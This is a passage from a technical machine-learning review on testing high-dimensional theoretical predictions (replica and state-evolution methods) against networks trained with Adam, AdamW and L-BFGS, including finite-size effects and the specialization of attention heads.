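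Many networks have symmetries that change the weights without changing the function or the penalty, so different runs may end at different weights that represent the same solution. In an attention layer with several heads, we can renumber the heads. In the single-head layer that Boncoraglio and colleagues study, the weight matrix $W$ enters only through $WW^\top$, so we can rotate its columns. They define their order parameters through $WW^\top$, which the rotation leaves unchanged. Catteau and colleagues put the heads of each run into a consistent order before averaging. Without this step, a head whose overlap is $0.6$ in half of the runs and $-0.6$ in the others would average to zero and appear to have learned nothing.

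The argument requires the full gradient, not gradients from mini-batches, which are small random samples of the data. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) studies mini-batch training on a simple problem. The loss is the squared distance to a data point that takes one of two values, so the expected loss is smallest at the mean of the data. With suitably decreasing step sizes, Adam converges to this mean for every batch size if and only if the data are symmetrically distributed, whereas ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) converges to it whether or not they are.

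Adam's denominator causes this bias. Suppose the data point is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. At the mean, 90% of gradients are small and positive, and the other 10% are large and negative. A large gradient raises $s$ in the same step that it enters $u$, so it counts for less than it should, and the weight drifts towards 0. With single samples and the default settings, a perturbative calculation gives a limit of about 0.0996 instead of 0.1. For strongly convex problems in which Adam stays bounded, Dereich and colleagues prove that the error falls in proportion to $(1-\beta_2)$ divided by the batch size, once the batch is large enough. More generally, *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2024) explains that mini-batch Adam follows a vector field whose zeros typically differ from those of the gradient.

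The effect of the batch size can be much larger when the loss is non-convex. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-layer convolutional network on synthetic image data. It proves that large-batch Adam reaches solutions with poor test error even with suitable weight decay, while small-batch Adam can reach nearly zero test error. Full-batch gradients are the safer choice for a comparison with state evolution, and they are practical for synthetic datasets of this size.

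### Unregularized networks with many exact fits

Without a penalty, a network with more weights than examples can often fit the data in infinitely many ways, and the fit it reaches depends on the optimizer. A simple case is a linear student with one training example, $x=(3,1)$ and $y=10$, leaving out the factor $1/\sqrt d$. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves only along $x$ and ends at $w=(3,1)$. Adam divides out the size of each gradient component, so it moves both weights equally and ends at $w=(2.5,2.5)$. Both solutions fit the example exactly, but on the input $(1,3)$ the first gives 6 and the second gives 10.

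Let the rows of $X$ be the training inputs and $y$ the vector of labels. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) proves that if some multiple of $\mathrm{sign}(X^\top y)$ fits all the labels, Adam started from zero converges to it, while gradient descent converges to the smallest-norm fit. State evolution with $\lambda\to0$ predicts the smallest-norm fit, so an unregularized Adam run can disagree with a correct prediction.

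Adaptive methods can generalize better or worse than gradient descent. Wilson and colleagues construct a classification problem in which gradient descent makes no errors on new data, while the adaptive solution labels every new input as positive. *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) reports cases in which adaptive methods reach a solution other than the minimum-norm one and classify new data more accurately.

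In classification, the stopping time also matters. The unregularized logistic loss on separable data has no minimum, so the weights keep growing and only their direction can converge. For $\lambda\to0$, the theory describes the direction with the largest Euclidean margin. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, show that full-batch Adam with a small positive $\epsilon$ first approaches the max-norm solution, a different direction that maximizes the margin relative to the largest weight. If the step sizes decrease as $1/\sqrt t$, Adam's updates become proportional to the gradient after on the order of $(\ln(1/\epsilon))^2$ steps, or about 340 for the default $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, up to a constant factor. The classifier is still close to the max-norm solution at that point. If the two margin criteria favour different directions, it gets measurably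 closer to the Euclidean one only after a number of steps that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$.

The batch size also changes the direction of Adam's solution. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, trained on ten Gaussian points in 50 dimensions with $\epsilon=0$. Full-batch Adam went to the max-norm solution, while Adam with a batch size of one went in a different direction, closer to the Euclidean solution.

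A positive $\lambda$ removes these ambiguities if the loss is convex and training runs to convergence. Stopping early makes the result depend on the optimizer again. Catteau and colleagues note that early stopping acts as a regularizer and makes the number of samples at which heads specialize depend on the learning rate. With a non-convex loss, several minima can remain even for $\lambda>0$. A later section covers this case.

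### L2 regularization and decoupled weight decay

In plain gradient descent, adding $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ to the loss has the same effect as shrinking every weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step. Many software libraries therefore call both "weight decay". Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the two differ for adaptive methods. With an L2 term in the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by $\sqrt{\tilde s}$ along with everything else. Their variant, AdamW, computes $u$ and $s$ from the unregularized loss and shrinks the weights separately:

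$$w_t=(1-\eta\lambda_W)\,w_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\tilde u_t}{\sqrt{\tilde s_t}+\epsilon}.$$

"Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization" proves that when an optimizer scales gradients differently for different weights, no L2 coefficient reproduces decoupled decay. On image classification, AdamW, which is Adam with decoupled decay, had about 15 percent lower test error than Adam with L2 regularization. AdamW is therefore often the better choice in practice, but it solves a different problem from Adam with L2 regularization.

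To see which one, let $G$ now be the gradient of the unregularized loss, and suppose that full-batch AdamW has converged. For each weight,

$$\frac{G_i}{|G_i|+\epsilon}=-\lambda_W\,w_i .$$

The left-hand side is always smaller than 1 in size, which caps the size of each weight at $1/\lambda_W$. For a weight well below this cap, $|G_i|$ is at most of order $\epsilon$, practically zero. AdamW thus minimizes the unregularized loss subject to this cap. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove this for $\epsilon=0$, $\beta_1\le\beta_2$ and a convex loss. For a non-convex loss, the point AdamW converges to satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of the same constrained problem.

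AdamW's weight decay and an L2 penalty can give very different test errors. For ridge regression with $\alpha=2$ and $\lambda=\Delta=\frac12$, state evolution predicts a test error of 0.28. With $\lambda_W=0.1$, AdamW limits the magnitude of each weight to 10. The unregularized least-squares weights have a mean square of 1.5, so the limit has no effect, and AdamW converges to ordinary least squares with an error of 0.5. Someone who treated AdamW's decay as an L2 penalty might mistake this gap for an error in the theory.

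With mini-batches, gradient noise keeps $s$ away from zero and AdamW behaves more like an L2 penalty. Loshchilov and Hutter show that if the scaling of each weight stayed fixed, decoupled decay would equal an L2 penalty with a strength proportional to each weight's typical gradient size. By this argument, a larger batch weakens the penalty because it reduces gradient noise. The scaling changes during training, so this is only a guide, but it is another reason to put the L2 term in the loss and use the full batch.

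### The protocol

1. **Draw a teacher and $n=\alpha d$ examples, and keep both fixed during training.** Fresh examples at every step would change the problem to online learning.
2. **Choose the starting weights deliberately.** Random weights have an overlap of order $1/\sqrt d$ with the teacher. Catteau and colleagues remove it by projecting the initial weights onto the space orthogonal to the hidden features. Starting near the teacher answers a different question. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, do this with a Monte Carlo sampler at $d=150$ to measure the best achievable error. Such a run can confirm that a predicted solution exists, but not that ordinary training finds it.
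3. **Train on the full L2-regularized loss until the gradient is negligible.** Adam can keep oscillating at a constant learning rate, so $\eta$ should decrease towards the end. For a convex loss, the distance to the minimizer is at most $\|\nabla\mathcal L\|/\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.01$ and a root-mean-square gradient of $10^{-5}$, the weights are off by at most 0.001 on average in the same sense.
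4. **Measure the overlaps, the training loss and the test error.** If a formula gives the test error in terms of $m$ and $q$, it is better to use it. Catteau and colleagues measure test errors on 1,000 new sequences. For a linear student, a test set of 1,000 examples would add an uncertainty of 4.5 percent to each measured squared error.
5. **Repeat with new datasets, and separately with new starting weights on the same dataset.** If the starting weights matter, there are several minima or training is incomplete. Catteau and colleagues change both together over ten seeds, which gives the total scatter but not its source.
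6. **Repeat at several values of $d$ with the same $\alpha$ and $\lambda$.**

The error bars of Boncoraglio and colleagues at $d=100$ are standard deviations over 64 instances, so the standard error of the mean is eight times smaller. A theoretical curve can therefore pass through every error bar and still differ significantly from the measured means.

### Four sources of disagreement

| Source of the gap | Test |
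|---|---|
| Finite $d$ | Increase $d$ at fixed $\alpha$; the gap shrinks |
| Incomplete optimization | Train longer, or continue from Adam's final weights with L-BFGS; the measured values move |
| Monte Carlo error in the theory | Solve the equations again with another seed or more draws; the curve moves |
| Wrong assumption | The gap survives all three tests |

Checking the solver first is easiest because it needs no training. Convergence can then be checked at one value of $d$ before $d$ is changed. Otherwise, solver errors and incomplete training can be hard to separate from the effect of $d$. In the online-learning analysis by Catteau and colleagues, the time before a head specializes grows as $\ln(\sqrt d/\sigma_0)$, where $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. With $\sigma_0=0.001$, increasing $d$ from $100$ to $10{,}000$ lengthens this time by a quarter. If other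 runs behave similarly, a fixed number of steps may be enough at small $d$ but not at large $d$, so the gap between predicted and measured test error would grow with $d$. The gradient is also small during this time, so a stalled run can look like a converged one. Adding a small perturbation to the weights and continuing the run distinguishes the two.

A gap that remains after all three tests can come from a failure of replica symmetry, from a solution of the equations other than the one training reaches, or from a mistake such as a mismatched $\lambda$. One can test for the first cause within the theory by checking the replicon condition. Boncoraglio and colleagues did this for every case they plot and found that the condition always held. To look for mistakes, one can run the same code on ridge regression, for which the answer is known.

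### How the gap shrinks with d

Ordinary least squares has an exact finite-size formula. For a linear teacher with label noise $\Delta$, Gaussian inputs and $n>d+1$, the average test error is

$$\frac{\Delta\,d}{n-d-1}\qquad\text{compared with the limit}\qquad\frac{\Delta}{\alpha-1}.$$

The formula gives the systematic shift of the mean, and the second moments of the inverse Wishart distribution give the scatter between datasets. As percentages of the limit and of the mean error, respectively, they are:

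| $d$ | Shift, $\alpha=2$ | Scatter, $\alpha=2$ | Shift, $\alpha=1.05$ | Scatter, $\alpha=1.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 20 | 25 | 102 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 6.5 |

In smooth problems with $n$ proportional to $d$, the scatter usually falls as $1/\sqrt d$ and the shift as $1/d$, although no general theorem guarantees these rates for every network in this report. If these rates hold, a plot of the mean error against $1/d$ should approach a straight line, whose intercept is the value to compare with the theory.

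The shift shrinks faster than the scatter as $d$ grows, so it is hard to detect at large $d$. At $\alpha=2$, it takes about $4d$ datasets to make the uncertainty of the mean as small as the shift, which is 400 at $d=100$ and 4,000 at $d=1{,}000$. Systematic offsets are therefore easier to detect with many small networks than with a few large ones.

If the number of weights grows as $d^2$, so does $n$. The scatter is then of order $1/\sqrt n$, or $1/d$, by the random-walk argument from the first section. This helps explain why Boncoraglio and colleagues can work at $d=100$, while Catteau and colleagues use dimensions in the thousands.

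### Near a transition

The least-squares error diverges at the singular point $\alpha=1$, and the columns for $\alpha=1.05$ show what happens near such a point. The shift depends on $(\alpha-1)d$ rather than on $d$ alone, so a network that is large by ordinary standards can still be too small.

A continuous phase transition causes a similar problem. In the limit, a new overlap is zero up to a critical $\alpha$ and then grows, often as the square root of the distance from it. At finite $d$, each dataset has its own threshold, which varies by order $1/\sqrt d$ if it depends on averages over the data. Averaging over datasets then smooths out the kink. With square-root growth, some datasets already have an overlap of order $d^{-1/4}$ at the predicted threshold. Up to a constant, this is 0.18 for $d=1{,}000$ and 0.10 for $d=10{,}000$, and halving it requires sixteen times the dimension. This argument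 is heuristic, and other kinds of transition have other exponents.

Plotting the absolute value of an overlap adds a small bias below the threshold that does not indicate early learning. If the overlap is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, its absolute value averages about $0.8/\sqrt d$, or 0.018 at $d=2{,}000$.

At a discontinuous transition, some runs can end in one solution and some in the other. The mean over runs then describes neither solution, so a histogram of the individual runs is more useful.

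Training also slows near a continuous transition because the loss becomes nearly flat in the direction of the new overlap, and Monte Carlo errors in the theory grow there. A gap confined to this region is therefore weak evidence against the theory. Catteau and colleagues suggest using the larger variation between seeds to locate candidate transitions, but note that finite-dimensional experiments alone cannot establish a true singularity.

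### Why matching test errors is not enough

The linear student from the first section has the same test error with $m=0.8$ and $q=0.7$ as with $m=0.75$ and $q=0.6$. The test error alone therefore cannot determine both overlaps, and errors in $m$ and $q$ can cancel.

A realistic mistake shows how much this can hide. Some authors write the penalty as $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$, while others, including Boncoraglio and colleagues, write $\lambda\|w\|^2$. Suppose someone solves the equations for the ridge example with $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda=\Delta=\frac12$, but trains with twice the intended penalty:

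| Quantity | Theory, $\lambda=0.5$ | Training, $\lambda=1$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.500 | 0.533 | +7% |
| $m$ | 0.500 | 0.382 | −24% |
| $q$ | 0.500 | 0.297 | −41% |
| Mean squared training residual | 0.250 | 0.394 | +58% |

The test error barely changes because $\lambda=\frac12$ minimizes it, and the error is nearly flat as a function of $\lambda$ around the minimum. With a few datasets at $d=100$, variation between datasets could easily hide the 7 percent difference. The mistake would be visible in the other three rows. Many studies tune $\lambda$ for the lowest test error, which makes the test error least sensitive to this kind of mistake.

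The training error also provides a check on the response $V$. In ridge regression, the mean squared residual on fresh labels is $(1+V)^2$ times the one on training labels, so measuring both gives $V$ directly.

The weights allow a more detailed test. For a single-unit student with an L2 penalty, the theory predicts that each trained weight is $m/\rho$ times the teacher's weight plus Gaussian noise of variance $q-m^2/\rho$. A scatter plot of student weights against teacher weights tests the slope and the variance and shape of the noise. For a matrix of weights, $q$ fixes only the sum of the squared singular values. Singular values of 1 and 1 give the same sum as $\sqrt2$ and 0, but a matrix with the second pair has lower rank. Boncoraglio and colleagues therefore compare the whole predicted distribution of singular values, including the fraction that are exactly zero, with their Adam runs.

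## Attention with a few heads

An attention head scores every token in a sequence, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens. If the number of heads stays fixed as $d$ grows, the order parameters are small matrices and the equations keep the form derived with the replica method. But the loss is not convex, so comparisons with trained networks matter more than for ridge regression.

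### Retrieving one token

Catteau and colleagues study a retrieval task, prompted by a sudden change with dataset size in BERT language models that a later section covers. A sequence has $L$ tokens, each a vector of $d$ numbers. All tokens contain standard Gaussian noise, and one token, at a random position $\epsilon$, also contains a signal:

$$X_\epsilon=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\theta_f\,k^\star_f+\text{noise}.$$

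The hidden features $k^\star_f$ are Gaussian vectors shared by all sequences, but their coefficients $\theta_f$ can vary between sequences. The label is the informative token itself, so the informative token is known for training sequences but not for new ones. The signal is weak compared with the noise in the same token. With $d=2{,}000$ and a coefficient of $\sqrt2$, the signal has a length of about 1.4 and the noise about 45.

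The student has $H$ heads with trainable vectors $k_h$. It averages their outputs with equal weights:

$$f(X)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar a_\ell X_\ell,\qquad \bar a_\ell=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{e^{z_{\ell h}}}{\sum_{j}e^{z_{jh}}},\qquad z_{\ell h}=\frac{X_\ell\cdot k_h}{\sqrt d}.$$

The loss on a sequence is $\|X_\epsilon-f(X)\|^2/2d$, and ERM adds the usual penalty $\frac\lambda2\sum_h\|k_h\|^2$. In high dimension, different tokens are nearly orthogonal and each has a squared length close to $d$. The loss then depends only on the attention weights:

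$$\frac12\Big(1-2\bar a_\epsilon+\sum_{\ell}\bar a_\ell^2\Big).$$

A student that gives every token the same weight has an error of $\frac12(1-1/L)$, or 0.45 for ten tokens. A student that puts all its weight on the informative token has an error of zero, and one that puts it all on a wrong token has an error of 1.

### The equations for several heads

Let $m$ be the $H\times F$ matrix with entries $k_h\cdot k^\star_f/d$, and $q$ the $H\times H$ matrix with entries $k_h\cdot k_{h'}/d$. The order of the tokens does not matter, so we can put the informative one first. On a fresh sequence, the scores that the heads give to token $\ell$ form a vector $\omega_\ell$ with

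$$\omega_1=m\theta+q^{1/2}\xi_1,\qquad \omega_\ell=q^{1/2}\xi_\ell\quad(\ell>1),$$

where the $\xi_\ell$ are vectors of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The test error is the average of the loss above, with the attention weights computed from these scores:

$$\mathcal E=\frac12\,\mathbb E\Big[1-2\bar a_1(\omega)+\sum_\ell\bar a_\ell(\omega)^2\Big].$$

On a training sequence, the scores move from $\omega$ to the proximal point, the matrix $Z$ that minimizes

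$$\frac12\Big(1-2\bar a_1(Z)+\sum_\ell\bar a_\ell(Z)^2\Big)+\frac12\sum_\ell(Z_\ell-\omega_\ell)^\top V^{-1}(Z_\ell-\omega_\ell).$$

With the force $g_\ell=V^{-1}(Z_\ell-\omega_\ell)$, the conjugates are

$$\hat m=\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[g_1\theta^\top\big],\qquad \hat q=\alpha\,\mathbb E\sum_\ell g_\ell g_\ell^\top,\qquad \hat V=-\alpha\,\mathbb E\sum_\ell\frac{\partial g_\ell}{\partial\omega_\ell},$$

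and the order parameters are

$$V=(\lambda I+\hat V)^{-1},\qquad m=V\hat m,\qquad q=V\big(\hat m\hat m^\top+\hat q\big)V .$$

These are the matrix equations of the replica section with $\rho=I$, because independent hidden features have almost no overlap. Only the informative token aligns the heads with the features, so $\hat m$ contains only $g_1$. All $L$ tokens add noise and stiffness, so $\hat q$ and $\hat V$ contain sums over tokens. The unregularized training error is the average minimum of the expression for $Z$, minus the average displacement term, $\mathrm{Tr}(\hat qV)/2\alpha$.

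### Identical, noise-fitting and specialized heads

The simplest case has two features and two heads. The coefficient of the constant feature is always $\sqrt{\nu_1}$, while that of the flipping feature is $+\sqrt{\nu_2}$ or $-\sqrt{\nu_2}$ with equal probability. Two identical heads can use the constant feature, but a small overlap with the flipping feature doesn't help them, because it would raise the informative token's score in half of the sequences and lower it in the other half. Two heads with opposite overlaps can each respond to one sign.

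An idealized example shows the size of the possible gain. Suppose $L=10$ and the heads use only the flipping feature. In every sequence, the head with the matching sign puts all its attention on the informative token, and the other head spreads its attention evenly over the nine wrong tokens. The average weights are $\frac12$ on the informative token and $\frac1{18}$ on each of the others, so the error is 0.14 instead of 0.45. The error cannot reach zero in this example because the student always gives both heads equal weight.

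Catteau and colleagues find three kinds of solution and distinguish them with $m$ and $q_\perp=(q_{11}+q_{22}-2q_{12})/2$, which is proportional to the squared distance between the two head vectors.

| Phase | Overlaps with the constant feature | Overlaps with the flipping feature | $q_\perp$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical heads | equal, positive | zero | zero |
| Noise-fitting heads | equal, positive | zero | positive |
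| Specialized heads | equal, positive | opposite, non-zero | positive |

With enough regularization, the student passes directly from the identical phase to the specialized phase as $\alpha$ increases. With weak regularization, the noise-fitting phase appears between them. In this phase, the heads differ only in directions orthogonal to both features, where they fit accidental patterns in the training set. Someone who inspected only the attention patterns would see two distinct heads and might conclude that they had specialized, although neither had learned the flipping feature.

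When the noise-fitting solution has the lowest loss, the heads need more data to specialize. The threshold in $\alpha$ therefore rises again as $\lambda$ becomes very small, and for some dataset sizes the heads specialize only at intermediate values of $\lambda$.

The identical-head solution becomes unstable towards noise-fitting when an average reaches 1, where the average has the same form as the one in the replicon condition but is applied to the difference between the heads. The assumption of replica symmetry is therefore also least secure where the penalty is weak. Catteau and colleagues support the assumption there by comparison with simulations, but leave open whether some parameter values need a theory with broken replica symmetry.

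### What the transition does to the test error

The overlap with the flipping feature is zero up to a critical $\alpha$ and then grows continuously as specialization sets in, so the test error has no jump. Changing the sign of the flipping feature leaves the error unchanged, so to leading order the error depends on the square of this overlap. If the overlap grows as the square root of the distance from the threshold, as is typical of such transitions, its square grows linearly and the slope of the test error changes abruptly at the threshold. The training error has a singularity at the same $\alpha$.

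The effect is more visible without a constant feature. In a second version of the task, each coefficient $\theta_f$ is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance $\nu_f$. Below the first threshold $m=0$, and the average attention on the informative token is exactly $1/L$. The test error is then

$$\mathcal E=\frac12\Big(1-\frac2L+\mathbb E\sum_\ell\bar a_\ell^2\Big),$$

which is smallest when attention is uniform. Any fitted noise makes the attention uneven and raises the error above the value for a student with zero weights. The test error of the trained student accordingly first rises with $\alpha$, and only falls once the heads begin to learn a feature.

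When features differ in strength, the heads learn the strongest first and the others at successively larger $\alpha$. Each newly learned feature adds another singularity to the error curve. Catteau and colleagues use two heads per feature, since each coefficient can have either sign. Their main example has two features with variances 5 and 4, five tokens and four heads. When both variances are 4, the thresholds for learning the two features coincide.

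The order in which the features appear is a property of the minimizer, since the equations do not describe the course of training. The Bayes-optimal estimator recovers the features in the same order. It starts to recover a Gaussian feature at $\alpha=1/\nu_f^2$, which is 0.04 for the stronger feature in the example and 0.0625 for the weaker one. The attention student needs more data than this for both features.

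### Comparison with L-BFGS

To test the predictions, Catteau and colleagues trained the layer with full-batch L-BFGS, a learning rate of 0.5 and a history of ten steps, until it converged. Each setting had ten seeds, and the starting weights were orthogonal to the hidden features, as described in the previous section. Three of their settings cover the phases described above:

| Task | Feature variances or squared coefficients | $L$ | Heads | $\lambda$ | $d$ |
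|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and flipping features | 0.1 and 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| Same task, weak penalty | 0.5 and 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.065 | 6,000 |
| Two Gaussian features | 5 and 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 4,000 |

In all three, the measured errors or overlaps follow the curves for the predicted global minimum, including where the overlaps split at the thresholds. Catteau and colleagues show the agreement in plots and call it a match, but do not quantify the remaining gap.

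The design of the experiment limits how small a gap it could detect. Each test error is an average over 1,000 new sequences. The loss on a sequence lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the test set contributes an uncertainty of at most 0.016 to one run and 0.005 to the mean of ten. Variation between training sets adds to this uncertainty. Measuring the overlaps requires no test set, but they also fluctuate randomly, by an amount of order $1/\sqrt d$.

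The match in the overlaps is stronger evidence than the match in the test error. It also shows that L-BFGS found specialized heads from an initialization with no information about the features. A plausible reason is that the transition is continuous. Beyond the threshold, the identical-head solution is unstable, so a small perturbation is enough to move training towards specialization. The experiment does not test Adam, which could reach a different minimum of this non-convex loss.

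### A student that also learns a readout

The multi-head task builds on a regression problem that *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) analysed with a single head. The label is now one number, $y=X_\epsilon\cdot v^\star/\sqrt d$, so the student has to find the informative token and learn which direction to read from it. The student has an attention vector $k$ and a readout vector $v$, each with its own $m$, $q$ and $V$. The calculation assumes that $k$ and $v$ have no overlap with each other or with each other's targets.

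If $a_\ell$ are the attention weights, the formula for the test error simplifies to

$$\mathcal E=1-2m_v\,\mathbb E[a_1]+q_v\,\mathbb E\sum_\ell a_\ell^2 .$$

With perfect attention, $a_1=1$ and the error reduces to $1-2m+q$, the same as for the linear student in the first section. With uniform attention, the error is at least $1-1/L$, however well the student learns $v^\star$.

Duranthon and colleagues compare softmax with linear attention, which weights each token by one plus its score, without normalizing the weights. In one version of the task, the informative token is the one with the largest product with a hidden vector $k^\star$. With unlimited data, softmax attention reaches zero error for any sequence length. For three tokens, their formula gives linear attention an error of 0.43, which approaches 1 as sequences get longer. In another version, the informative token contains a shift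 of strength $\nu$ along $k^\star$. The error of softmax attention then falls exponentially with $\nu$, while the error of linear attention falls only as $1/\nu$.

For finite datasets, they trained with full-batch L-BFGS from random starting weights and chose $n$ and $d$ so that $\sqrt{nd}=10^4$. At $\alpha=1$ both $n$ and $d$ are 10,000, and at $\alpha=4$ the dimension $d$ is 5,000. When the penalties are tuned for the lowest test error, they call the agreement with the theory excellent, and softmax has a lower error than linear attention in every setting they tested. They also ran a stricter test, comparing theory and training at several fixed penalties and averaging over ten instances.

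With fixed penalties, there are two exceptions, both for softmax with weak regularization. The first is in the version with the largest product, where L-BFGS ended with an error above the predicted one. Starting from the true vectors $k^\star$ and $v^\star$ gave a clearly lower training loss and restored the agreement, so the random starts had missed the global minimum. The second exception occurs for a weak shift, $\nu=1$, and its cause is still unknown. Duranthon and colleagues suggest either a failure of replica symmetry or numerical errors in solving the equations.

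### Attention against linear classifiers

The analysis doesn't need to assume replica symmetry if training first fixes the attention and then solves a convex problem. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) uses this approach for a detection task. Negative examples are sequences of pure noise. In positive examples, $R$ of the $L$ tokens also contain a signal $\tau u$, where $u$ is a fixed unit vector and $\tau$ is the signal strength. The positions of these tokens vary between examples.

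The attention classifier computes scores $s_\ell=X_\ell\cdot k$, turns them into weights $a_\ell$ with a softmax of $\beta s_\ell$, and outputs the sign of $\sum_\ell a_\ell X_\ell\cdot w+b$. One linear baseline averages the tokens before classifying them, and the other applies a separate weight vector at each position.

Averaging dilutes the signal, leaving a shift of $\tau R/L$ in the direction $u$ against noise of size $1/\sqrt L$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is $\tau R/\sqrt L$. For equally frequent classes, the lowest possible error is $\Phi(-\tau R/2\sqrt L)$, where $\Phi$ is the Gaussian distribution function. With $L=10{,}000$, one informative token and $\tau=8$, this error is 48 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

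Attention can do far better on the same data. If $k=w=u$ and $\beta$ is very large, the output is the highest score in the sequence plus $b$. The highest score among 10,000 noise tokens is usually about 4, while the informative token scores about 8. With a threshold of 5, the classifier mislabels about 0.2 percent of examples. Barnfield and colleagues prove that, for long sequences, attention can reach vanishing error with a signal that grows only logarithmically with $L$, whereas both linear classifiers need one that grows as $\sqrt L$.

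This comparison assumes the best possible weights. To study learning, Barnfield and colleagues keep $L$ finite and let $n$ and $d$ grow together. They take two gradient steps on the attention vector, then fully optimize the readout $w$ and bias $b$. They prove that two steps are enough to give $k$ a non-zero overlap with $u$, so attention favours the informative tokens.

The test error of such a classifier again depends on a few overlaps. We can write $w=ck+w_\perp$ with $w_\perp$ orthogonal to $k$. Given the scores, the only remaining randomness in the output comes from $w_\perp$ and is Gaussian. For an example with label $y=\pm1$, the probability of an error is therefore

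$$\mathbb E\,\Phi\!\left(-y\,\frac{b+c\sum_\ell a_\ell s_\ell+\tau\,(w_\perp\!\cdot u)\,A}{\|w_\perp\|\sqrt{\sum_\ell a_\ell^2}}\right),$$

where $A$ is the total attention on informative tokens, which is zero for negative examples. The hard part is to find the overlaps that training produces. Barnfield and colleagues derive exact asymptotic expressions for the test error and training loss, and prove them for general convex losses, including the logistic loss. Their proof follows the effect of leaving out one training example, the same idea that gave the proximal map its meaning in the replica section.

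They also calculate each classifier's capacity, the largest dataset it can typically separate without error. Comparing the capacities gives a second measure of attention's advantage over the linear baselines.

The proof covers only this training procedure. With an L2 penalty, the choice of optimizer does not matter in the convex readout stage. But replacing the two gradient steps with Adam steps would change the attention vector, and the prediction would no longer apply.

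### Earlier models, and a test with Adam

Before these studies, researchers had already compared predictions for narrow networks with non-convex losses to the results of training with Adam. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Denoising Autoencoders* (2023), Cui and Zdeborová studied a network that recovers a clean vector $x$ from $\tilde x=\sqrt{1-\Delta}\,x+\sqrt\Delta\,\xi$. The network has one hidden unit and a trainable skip connection $b$, and its output is $b\tilde x+w\tanh(w\cdot\tilde x/\sqrt d)/\sqrt d$. The clean data come from two Gaussian clusters with opposite means of length 1 and variance 0.09 in every direction.

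In high dimension, the skip connection is

$$b=\frac{0.09\sqrt{1-\Delta}}{0.09\,(1-\Delta)+\Delta},$$

or 0.117 for $\Delta=\frac12$. The squared error at this noise level is about 59 for $d=700$, almost all of it from the term that a network with only a skip connection would have too. Cui and Zdeborová therefore plot the difference between the errors of the two networks, which is at most a few tenths. Plotting the total would have hidden even a large mistake in the part that depends on the hidden unit.

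Cui and Zdeborová trained with full-batch Adam at $d=700$, $\alpha=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, using a learning rate of 0.05 for 2,000 epochs and averaging over ten instances. They describe the agreement with the theory as compelling for the error and very good for the alignment of the weights with the cluster means. At high noise, the full network does worse than the skip connection alone, even though setting $w=0$ would make them equal. The theory predicts this overfitting and the Adam runs reproduce it. Cui and Zdeborová infer that the loss landscape is probably benign in this case, since Adam matched the theory without any guarantee of finding the global minimum.

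A year later, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to attention in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*. They studied a layer that receives the tokens together with fixed vectors encoding their positions. The teacher mixes tokens partly by position and partly by content. The student's order parameters include its overlaps with the position vectors and with the teacher's weights.

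The loss has a positional minimum, where attention depends on token positions, and a semantic minimum, where it depends on token content. As $\alpha$ grows, the global minimum switches from positional to semantic. With enough data, the attention layer then outperforms a linear model that can use only positions. Unlike the onset of specialization in the multi-head layer, this transition is between two separate minima, so a training run can remain in the positional one after the semantic one has become lower. Cui's review contains the comparison with Adam for an attention layer mentioned earlier.

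| Work | Student | Training | Dimension | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and Zdeborová | autoencoder, one hidden unit | full-batch Adam | 700 | compelling |
| Duranthon and colleagues | one head and a readout | full-batch L-BFGS | $10^4/\sqrt\alpha$ | excellent, with exceptions at weak regularization |
| Catteau and colleagues | two or four heads | full-batch L-BFGS | 2,000 to 6,000 | curves match, no numerical gap given |

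## Wide networks and high-rank attention

When the student's width $p$ is proportional to $d$, there are about $d^2$ overlaps between units, too many for the earlier form of the replica calculation.

Networks with quadratic activations avoid this problem, as do attention layers that use the same matrix for queries and keys. In both, the output depends on the weights only through one symmetric $d\times d$ matrix $S$. We can treat $S$ as a single weight vector with about $d^2/2$ entries, so the order parameters are again the scalars $m$, $q$ and $V$. The sample complexity becomes $\alpha=n/d^2$, and the equations now depend on all the eigenvalues of the teacher's matrix.

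### Training as matrix estimation

Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *The Nuclear Route*, study a student with $p$ hidden units and output

$$f_W(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\left[\Big(\frac{w_k\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\Big)^2-\frac{\|w_k\|^2}{d}\right].$$

The subtracted term makes the average output zero. The teacher has the same form with $p_\star$ units, and its labels contain Gaussian noise of variance $\Delta$. ERM minimizes $\sum_\mu(y_\mu-f_W(x_\mu))^2+\lambda\|W\|_F^2$, where the rows of $W$ are the vectors $w_k$ and $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. With

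$$S=\frac{W^\top W}{\sqrt{pd}},\qquad X_\mu=\frac{x_\mu x_\mu^\top-I}{\sqrt d},$$

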